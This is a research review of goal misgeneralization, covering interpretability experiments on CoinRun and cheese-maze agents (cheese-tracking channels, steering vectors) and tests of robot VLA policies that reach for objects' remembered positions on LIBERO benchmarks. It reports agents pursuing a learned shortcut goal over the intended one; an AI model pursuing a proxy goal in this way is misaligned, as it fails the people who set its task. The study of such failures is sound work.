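Much of the evidence suggests that networks use position when training makes it useful, rather than favouring it everywhere. In Islam, Jia and Bruce's tests, a version of VGG trained to outline objects in pictures scored 0.982, while a version with the same design trained to classify them scored 0.742. Outlining objects depends more on where they are than classifying them does.

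A network's design also affects how much it relies on position. Kayhan and van Gemert also tried convolution with enough padding for every weight of a filter to pass over every pixel. That network scored 89.7% on the red and green pictures whether or not the classes had swapped places, even though vertical position perfectly predicted the class in training.

Dense layers can make a network less sensitive to position. In image classifiers, *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) found that the dense layers reduced sensitivity to shifts even more than the convolutional layers did. Many earlier classifiers were trained with objects in one place and did no better than chance when the objects were elsewhere. But *CNNs Can Learn To Be Invariant To Translation* argues that a network can learn to ignore such shifts. A dense layer can learn to treat an object the same way in two places if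 it is trained on the object in both.

Agents also learn to follow objects when position is uninformative, as the yellow-line and keys-and-chests agents did. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) randomly swapped neighbouring values in the channels during training, which made exact position a less reliable cue. This improved agents' performance on new Procgen levels.

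## What researchers found inside game-playing networks

An agent's route doesn't show which signals in its network produced it, so researchers have looked for those signals in agents that play CoinRun and the cheese maze. They usually search for a channel whose values follow an object on the screen, then change those values while the agent plays and watch what it does.

### A coin detector in an agent that ran past coins

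Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network with five convolutional layers on the original version of CoinRun until the agent failed only about one level in 200. They wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. Write $a$ for the activations, the numbers that one layer computes from an image, and $F(a)$ for the estimate that the rest of the network derives from them. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each activation $a_i$ the share

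$$a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The shares add up to $F(a)-F(0)$, the difference between the actual estimate and the one the network would give if every activation in the layer were zero. Hilton and colleagues used these shares to pick out a few features, each made up of one or more channels, and looked at the image patches where each feature was strongest. One feature responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the estimate and hazards lowered it. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, briefly raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98%, as if it were a coin.

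Hilton and colleagues tested the buzzsaw feature by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received it. In 10,000 levels, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32.2%, so the edited agent could still partly detect them. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

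The coin feature is harder to interpret because every training level ended with both a coin and a long wall. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. A positive contribution from the coin therefore does not show that the critic would value a coin anywhere else.

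jbkjr and Langosco saw an agent using this published network run past the moved coin. When the coin was moved, it generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Coins now appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton cautioned that the method displays only the features with the most influence on the images it receives, so a separate coin feature might have existed with too little influence to be selected. The network could detect coins in ordinary levels even though the agent did not go out of its way to get them.

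Features were easier to recognize in networks that had trained on more levels. Two researchers judged the features of networks trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable at the low end and 84% at the high end. Their judgments were subjective, and they could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features tend to form for whatever varies across the training levels. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clearest features were object detectors. But no training level separated the coin from the end of the level, so by the same reasoning one would not expect a feature for the coin that was independent of its position there.

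### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The maze agent trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 region is better to study because it sometimes goes out of its way for the cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Mini and colleagues used the three distances described earlier to predict its choices at decision squares, and were right 82.4% of the time.

When Mini and colleagues removed the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Removing either of the other two distances left it close to 82%. The cheese's distance from its old location was therefore a better predictor than its distance from the mouse. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go even two for cheese further from the corner.

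There is less evidence that the mouse responds to the straight-line distance to the cheese than to the number of steps. The two effects are hard to separate because cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also only a few steps away. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. In all 13, more steps made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. Straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks, and in a fourth, a greater distance made the mouse slightly more likely to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of the number of steps.

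### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through the channels that changed when the cheese disappeared from the picture. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and the positive spot moved when the cheese moved. Setting the channel to zero made the mouse slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other visible effects. Mini and colleagues inspected the rest and found 11 channels that followed the cheese.

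A convolutional layer preserves the arrangement of the picture, so any channel that detects cheese will also show where it is. To test whether the mouse's choices depend on these channels, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, recorded the 11 channels, and copied their values into the network while it processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

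They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the mouse's most likely action changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the mouse's choice, mostly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information about the maze.

A broader test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of all the actions changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

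| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the cheese-tracking channels, about 70% of the change occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares. The second suggestion fits the larger effect at decision squares.

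### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then wrote in a false signal by hand instead of using the second maze. They set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching another part of the maze, and did not change the other 32,767 numbers in the layer. The mouse often went to the place they had marked and ignored the real cheese. They had chosen 5.5 by trying different values on one maze, but it worked in others too.

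The edit worked best when the target was in the upper right. While discussing the first results, one researcher estimated offhand that editing all 11 channels would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for those in the bottom right.

For a more systematic measure, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by

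$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps from the start to the target and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. This is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The difference is larger than it looks. If a target were ten steps away, those scores would mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking there without a single wrong step.

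Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also pass on the cheese's location in ways that Mini and colleagues had not found.

The scores also fell as the target moved further from the path between the start and the top right corner, partly because the mouse seldom leaves that path even without the edit. Mini and colleagues compared each score with the one for the unedited network and found that the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target at every distance. But the false cheese competed with the mouse's tendency to head for the corner, which the edit did not remove. The same tendency appeared in the copying experiment, where the mouse usually went to the top right even when the copied channels came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right.

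### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer at once. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. If $A$ stands for the layer's 32,768 activations, the cheese vector is

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{with cheese}) - A(\text{without cheese}).$$

The researchers then subtracted this fixed vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. On the starting square, this trivially gives the exact activations for a maze without cheese. But the activations change once the mouse moves, so the same vector might not have worked on other squares.

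At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector did not just disrupt the network.

The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. In many mazes, the subtraction made the mouse behave just as it did with the cheese removed, though in a few it did not.

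Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. Grietzer suggested that the network already detected the cheese, so strengthening that signal had no effect.

### The top-right vector

In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner, who supervised the project, looked for a similar vector for the corner. Some mazes do not reach the extreme top right of the picture, and Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the corner in mazes that do. Turner therefore opened a corridor to that spot in a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one.

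Adding this top-right vector in the original maze often sent the mouse all the way to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously settled in a nearby dead end. A vector from one maze worked in some others, although vectors from small mazes could send the mouse towards the middle of a large one. Making the vector five times as strong sometimes changed little, but making it 20 times as strong broke down the mouse's behaviour. Turner could also get both effects at once by adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector.

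But subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect on how likely the mouse was to go to the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

Grietzer's idea about the cheese vector suggests one possible explanation. The top-right vector came from opening a corridor, so it may signal an open corridor at the top right. Subtracting it in a maze with no such corridor would remove a signal that was not there, just as adding the cheese vector supplies a signal that is already there. If so, the vector contains information that the mouse's preference for the corner acts on, not the preference itself. Mini and colleagues instead suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority, but that does not explain why subtracting the vector fails to lower it.

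The experiments therefore revealed more about how the network steers the mouse to the cheese, the intended goal, than about how it steers the mouse to the top right corner, the shortcut. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese and could make the mouse ignore it. They found no similar channels for the corner and no edit that stopped the mouse from going there. The corner is also harder to study this way because every maze has one, whereas an experimenter can delete the cheese from the image and see what changes in the network.

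Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks in Langosco and colleagues' series. It worked, with varying clarity, on all of them except the one trained with the cheese always in the exact corner. That network ignored cheese elsewhere, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

### Channels for directions

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, just before the network flattens its channels into a list. It compares pairs of mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other, to find channels that respond differently. Channel 121 showed the clearest difference. Its values added up to 36.7 when the mouse had to go up and 1.9 when it had to go right. Channel 73 responded more strongly when the mouse had to go right.

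The author then tested both channels in random mazes of 25 by 25 squares. The table covers only mazes where the mouse was on a decision square and the channel's total was above 30, a strong signal for that channel's direction.

| Outcome | Up channel, cheese in the usual region | Up channel, cheese elsewhere | Right channel, cheese in the usual region | Right channel, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
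| Mouse followed the signal, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 33% |
| Mouse followed the signal, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse did not follow the signal | 0.3% | 4.9% | 2% | 2% |

The mouse followed a strong signal almost every time, wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was in its usual region, the signal pointed along the path to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, the signal pointed towards the corner in most mazes. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in its usual region, and the analysis did not correct for this.

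To test whether channel 121 moves the mouse, it was set to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The change turned failure into success in 15.7% of all the mazes and success into failure in 3.5%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up, but not that it represents the top right corner, because the mouse starts in the bottom left and any change that made it go up less often would probably have helped.

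A channel that pushes the mouse up is also useful when the cheese is above it, so an engineer could not remove the shortcut just by deleting the channel. The information is also not confined to a few channels. In one maze, zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important changed the mouse's behaviour a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* suggests that many such channels each push for a direction and that the last layers add up the pushes. Some channels respond to the path to the cheese and others to the path to the corner. The author guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and only later to go for the cheese, and that training stopped before it lost the earlier habit. Testing this guess would require looking at the network at different stages of training.

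### The first layers, and mazes without cheese

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In the first layer, they saw channels for walls, paths and corners, but none for the mouse or the cheese. In the next block of layers, several channels responded near the mouse, but still none responded specifically to the cheese. They thought the network might be ignoring the cheese because it had always been in a similar place during training, or that the picture might be too coarse at that stage.

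The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found slightly deeper in such a network count against the first explanation, as does another experiment by Trim and Grayston. When they grouped positions in the maze by their values across all the first layer's channels, they could pick out the cheese, even though no single channel isolated it. Examining channels one at a time can therefore miss something that the network represents.

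Trim and Grayston also built a few mazes by hand. In one without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of more than 80%. That could have been a simple preference for going up, so they built another in which up was open but the route led left, and the mouse went left with a probability of 96%. To test whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. It went left less than 10% of the time. Each test used a single maze, so the results illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

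### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their first write-up objected that it might instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the mouse's motivation. Changing a person's belief about where the shops are would also change where they walk, without changing what they want to buy.

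The researchers replied that different cheese channels appeared to affect the mouse under different conditions, so each might feed a slightly different tendency to pursue cheese. Editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channel 55 worked more widely. They also argued that any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that do not look like motivations. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole part of the network that draws the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. Channel 55 belongs to the motivation under that definition, even if it only registers a location.

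The reader accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it may be impossible to predict how it will act on a false belief. The researchers agreed, and said they were more interested in how training produces motivations.

Most of the experiments fit the reader's interpretation of the channels. Subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding it has no effect. In the bottom right, both real cheese and a false cheese signal often fail to attract the mouse. Something later in the network must give a cheese signal more weight near the top right than elsewhere. The positional shortcut is probably in that weighting, but none of these experiments isolated it.

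Mini and colleagues think the mouse has several goals. Their view comes from shard theory, which holds that each goal becomes active in situations like those where the agent once earned a reward. The theory led them to predict that the mouse would respond to how close the cheese looked. The strong effect of the cheese's distance from the corner fits the theory, but it would also fit a network with a single cheese detector and later layers that had learned to use the detector's signal mainly in the top right.

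Some agents do appear to plan. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues, who found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning planned by searching from both ends of a problem. They could not redirect the agent to a new goal in that environment, so their work could not settle the reader's objection.

### An agent with several targets

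The cheese maze has only one object to find, but a later study used Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers. They placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network's activity as the agent approached. Mostly the same channels responded to all four objects, but at a different overall level for each.

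The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went for the green key in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52% of trials.

A likely reason is that the activations change as the agent makes progress. They were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose to nearly zero once it had collected the object there. Adding a constant to all the activations may therefore have made the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. This does not explain why subtracting a constant led the agent to the red key.

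When the researchers set the values in three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. They then shuffled the objects, and the agent still avoided the arms they had set to zero. They could produce this effect with 13 of the layer's 32 channels. These channels thus marked places for the agent to visit, regardless of which object was there.

The evidence comes from one game and mostly from a single stage of training. Some of the added constants pushed the activations outside their normal range, but setting the activations to zero did not, so the zeroing experiment is more convincing. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Mini and colleagues could smooth out channel 55's negative values and still redirect the mouse almost as well. Searching for channels that activate strongly at one object's location worked in the maze, but it would probably have missed the signals that guided the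 agent in Heist.

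## Robots that reach for an object's old place

Most robot policies known to reach for an object's old place are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. If someone moves a bottle and asks one of these robots to pick it up, the arm often goes to where the bottle stood in the demonstrations, much as the maze agent went to an empty corner.

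### A benchmark with nearly fixed positions

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should carry over what it has learned. It has since become the standard test for VLAs, usually as four suites of ten tasks. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. In the Spatial suite, the instruction identifies a bowl by its location. The Goal suite has ten different tasks in one scene, and in the Long suite the robot does two tasks in a row.

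Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task, with the objects in almost the same positions every time. The test scenes are also nearly identical to the training scenes. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared each test scene with the most similar demonstration. In 90% of the scenes in the Object suite, the objects were on average within 0.3 cm of their positions in that demonstration. Even in the Long suite, the figure was only 1.7 cm.

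A policy can therefore succeed without locating any object, by recognizing the task and repeating the movement that goes with it, since an error of a few millimetres would rarely stop a gripper from closing around a bottle. Such a policy can get the same ordinary LIBERO score as one that looks for the object.

### What happens when the objects move

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed one aspect of LIBERO's scenes at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA and two policies from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. Policies that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to nearly zero when the objects' positions changed, except that π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in the Goal suite. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, π0.5 scores 20% in the Spatial suite, 17% in Object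 and 8% in Long, while OpenVLA and π0 score zero in all four suites.

When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These are individual examples and don't show how often the arm behaves this way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies repeat memorized movements regardless of what is in front of the arm, but later tests of π0.5 suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

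The policies did much better with new colours or a reworded instruction, because the demonstrated movement still worked. An overall LIBERO-PRO score is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can find a moved object. OpenVLA scores 52% overall but completed none of the tests with changed positions.

### Changed layouts and a different starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, two of which concern positions. A layout change adds distracting objects, moves the target or does both, while a starting-pose change alters only the arm's initial position. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same tests on two newer policies, π0.5 and VLANeXt. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites for the newer policies.

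| Policy | Source | Standard tasks | Changed layout | Changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| VLANeXt | Higham and colleagues | 96.4 | 80.1 | 67.0 |
| π0.5 | Higham and colleagues | 98.0 | 88.0 | 79.8 |

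The layout scores make the policies look better at finding a moved target than they are. When Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of layout change, adding distractors barely affected five of the policies, but moving the target sharply lowered their success. The researchers take this as evidence that the policies had learned where objects usually are instead of what they look like.

The starting-pose results are harder to interpret. The objects are still in their usual places, so a policy that heads for a memorized location would go to the right one. Low scores could mean the policy had memorized a whole movement from one starting point, or that it could not control the arm from an unfamiliar pose. The second would be a capability failure, and a success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

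### Two different position tests

LIBERO-PRO's usual position test is harsher than the layout change in LIBERO-Plus. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), it swaps objects' positions, whereas LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distractors. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on both. It succeeded in 85.8% of episodes with the LIBERO-Plus layout change, but only 31.7% with the LIBERO-PRO swap, averaged over three suites.

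LIBERO-PRO has a second position test, which is easy to confuse with the swap but isn't reported on the leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's files for the Object suite include versions in which only the object to be picked up moves, by 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 cm along one side of the table. Zhou and colleagues had used these versions to plot success against distance, but didn't define their units. The files show that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 14 cm and π0.5 beyond 28 cm.

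Singh and Kanjilal ran both tests on π0.5. It succeeded about 91% of the time after a 7 cm shift, 60% after 14 cm, and 7% or 11% after 28 cm, depending on the direction. At 35 cm it never succeeded, even in the episodes where the objects were within reach. After a swap, it succeeded 19.5% of the time.

The shift measures how far a policy will depart from its usual movement. According to *RHO* (2026), the Object swap moves the target about 16 cm along one axis and also puts a randomly chosen object in its old place. If the arm picks up that object, it has followed the location instead of the name.

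Some swaps move the destination instead of the object to be picked up, so a failure after a swap does not always mean that the arm went to the object's old place. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. In the Spatial suite, π0 first closed the gripper on the right object in 90% of episodes but completed only 8.4% of the tasks. In the Object suite, five of the six policies they tested reached the moved object in fewer than 1% of episodes, and π0.5 reached it in 22%.

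How far an object has moved matters even if nothing takes its old place. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects from the Goal suite and left their old places empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the target in every episode when the object had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% when it had moved 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% when it had moved farther. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%.

### Scores in late 2026

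The table gives success rates after a swap, in per cent. GR00T-N1.7 is a VLA from NVIDIA.

| Policy | Source | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Chen and colleagues | 47 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
| π0.5, trained with rearranged scenes | Chen and colleagues | 74 | 71 | 56 | 35 |
| RageVLA, smaller version | Singh and Kanjilal | 53 | 94 | 36 | 51 |

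All four learned by imitation. The same policy can score differently in different evaluations. For example, π0.5 scores 20% in the Spatial suite on the leaderboard but 47% here. An average can also obscure large differences between objects. *RHO* reports that after a swap in the Object suite, π0.5 always succeeded with the barbecue sauce and succeeded 54% of the time with the butter, but almost never with anything else. Those two objects alone would bring the suite's average to about 15%, so π0.5 has not learned to find moved objects in general, even unreliably.

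Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on demonstrations in which a program had moved almost every object to a new place. The policy also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate detector. To test whether it used this list, the researchers assigned each object another object's position in the list and left the camera images unchanged. In LIBERO's original scenes, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A memorized movement would still have worked there, so the policy was acting on the listed positions. The researchers did not test the rearranged demonstrations and the list separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

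*Beyond Which* (2026) reports that another recent VLA scores 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO and 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus, but these overall scores include tests with changes unrelated to position.

Reinforcement learning has also produced a policy that copes fairly well with swaps. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO without demonstrations, rewarding it only for completing tasks. It scored 74.4% on the standard tasks and 57.5% after a swap. It lost only about 17 points even though its training scenes had the objects in their usual places, much like the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end.

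This does not show that reinforcement learning prevents positional shortcuts, since the CoinRun and maze agents were trained with it and still learned them. Tang and colleagues used a model that had already learned a great deal about images and language and that produces reasoning in words before each movement. They suggest this reasoning may explain the model's advantage, but they did not train a similar model by imitation for comparison.

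In another approach, a language model writes a program to control the robot. The coding agent in *RHO* succeeded in 53% of Spatial swaps and 50.6% of Goal swaps, but in only 12.2% of Object swaps. Its program included a grasping routine that the agent had fitted by hand, which failed when the object moved. So a program can depend on an object's position even when no neural network has learned that dependence.

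### The wrong object, tracked accurately

Chen and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction in 381 runs of π0.5 and labelled each run by hand to find out what the arm does when it fails. In 69% of the runs, the arm followed a familiar movement. It usually performed the original task, but sometimes performed another task from the demonstrations or a mixture of two. In 27%, it did what the changed task required, or nearly did. In the other 4%, its movements had no clear purpose.

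A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the movement was familiar. The share of familiar movements rises to 87% if we exclude changes that left the familiar movement roughly correct. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar movements in 73% of the same tests and collapsed in 13%. Most of these failures look more like goal misgeneralization than a capability failure, because the arm still grasps and places objects skilfully.

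Three of the tests used the Object suite and kept the original instruction. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm went for the object now in the target's old place in 25 of 30 runs. They then combined the two changes, swapping the objects and shifting the one in the target's old place by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the arm followed this wrong object to its new position and picked it up.

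Only the image showed that the object had moved, so an arm that replayed fixed coordinates or ignored the camera would have closed its gripper 10 cm from the object. The policy used the image to aim but did not use it to check that it was aiming at the right object.

π0.5 also used the instruction. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the policy carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so the new words must have affected its choice, but they led to another familiar movement instead of the one they described.

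Chen and colleagues call this *instruction-action binding*. The instruction selects a familiar kind of movement and the image adjusts its details, but the policy does not combine the two to work out which object to reach for. It therefore relies on a rough area of the table rather than an exact point. This fits the shift tests, in which π0.5 usually succeeded after a 7 cm shift but rarely after a 28 cm one. The maze agent may similarly have learned to go to the corner region and take whatever cheese it found there.

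In the three Object tests, the instruction and most of the scene stayed the same, so either could have caused the arm to reach for the old place. Zhang and colleagues separated these two influences and found that their importance differs between policies.

### An error in how the benchmark gives instructions

Some of LIBERO-PRO's other scores are unreliable because of an error in its released code. When the benchmark changes a task or its wording, it writes the new instruction into the task's file, but the code that runs the policy reads the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The policy therefore receives the old instruction, while the scoring program checks whether it has done the new task.

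Chen and colleagues corrected this by reading the instruction from inside the file, as the benchmark's maintainers recommend. With the correction, π0.5 averaged 26% on changed tasks, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. To check that the tasks were possible, they wrote a program and gave it the exact position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 scored 11%.

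The error probably affects Tang and colleagues' comparison of their model with π0.5 on changed tasks, because the 0.75% score they give π0.5 comes from the benchmark's published results. It does not affect the swap, which does not change the instruction.

### Replacing what the action module reads

In π0.5, a vision-language model turns the camera images and instruction into a large set of numbers, which a separate action module uses to produce a movement. Chen and colleagues tested whether these numbers determine where the arm goes. While the robot was doing one task, they replaced the numbers at every decision with those from the start of another task. They did this for 50 pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also present in the first scene.

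With the replacement, the hand ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 runs that used the original task's numbers. A similar replacement in GR00T-N1.7 redirected the hand in 121 of 200 runs. Neither robot completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement numbers came from a single moment and contained no current information about the scene.

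The numbers therefore affect which object the arm approaches. But they came from both the other task's images and its instruction, so this test does not show which of the two redirected the arm. In a narrower test, Chen and colleagues kept the images and substituted only the numbers that different instructions would produce. The change in the planned movement was closer in direction to the matching task's demonstration (average cosine similarity 0.44) than to the other tasks' demonstrations (0.18). The instruction alone can influence the planned movement, although this test covered single decisions instead of whole runs.

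### Why the demonstrations allow it

A policy can ignore the instruction and still perform almost as well if the image nearly always reveals which instruction comes with it. Chen and colleagues show that a policy can also choose its movement from the instruction alone if each instruction nearly always comes with the same movement.

Both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement step by step. Let $a$ be the demonstrated movement and $z$ the noise. At time $t$, between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$, along with $t$, the image $s$ and the instruction $\ell$, and learns to predict the direction $a - z$. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average direction given these inputs, $\mathbb{E}[a - z \mid x_t, t, s, \ell]$.

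Suppose that $k(\ell)$, which identifies the familiar task that the instruction refers to, is almost enough to determine the demonstrated movement. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a-z \mid x_t,t,s,\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a-z \mid x_t,t,k(\ell)],$$

and a policy that uses only $k(\ell)$ to choose where to go fits the demonstrations almost as well as one that also examines the scene. This shows that the shortcut is compatible with the data, not that training must produce it.

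More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would still pair each instruction with one movement. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations. Using all the data instead of a quarter raised the success rate after a swap by at most about four percentage points in three of the suites, and lowered it from 40% to 24% in the Object suite. Each result comes from a single training run.

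### One instruction, different movements

Chen and colleagues therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They took an existing demonstration, mirrored or shifted the scene, and transformed the path of the robot's hand to match. They then replayed the new path in the simulator and kept it only if the robot completed the task.

Their full method, *equivariant counterfactual training*, also puts each original demonstration and its altered version in the same training update. If $L_\theta$ is the ordinary imitation error of a policy with weights $\theta$, training minimizes the average of

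$$L_\theta(s,\ell,a) + L_\theta(s',\ell,a')$$

over such pairs. The instruction $\ell$ is the same in both terms, so a policy that chooses its movement from the instruction alone cannot fit both well.

In a comparison with matched training settings, this raised π0.5's average success after a swap from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, since adding them without pairing raised success to 56%. Pairing added 2 to 5 points in three suites and nothing in the Object suite. The improvement was not due to training on the test layouts, since even the most similar of the new scenes differed from a swapped test scene by an average of 6.4 cm per object.

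What the policies learned depended on what varied in their training data. When an instruction in the Spatial suite named a new destination, the standard π0.5 still put the bowl at the original one in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 after the new training. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data was about the same black bowl, so the policies never had to use the object's name.

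### Why front-back mirroring failed

For the Object suite, the researchers first mirrored each scene from front to back, which cut the policy's success on the standard tasks from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%, and adding a sideways or forward shift to the front-to-back mirroring raised it to 97%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the front-back mirror changed where the arm had to go but left the most noticeable parts of the scene in similar areas of the image. The policy had to learn two different movements for the same instruction and two similar images, so it had too little information to choose between the movements. With a left-right mirror or an added shift, the images differed enough for the policy to tell which movement was right.

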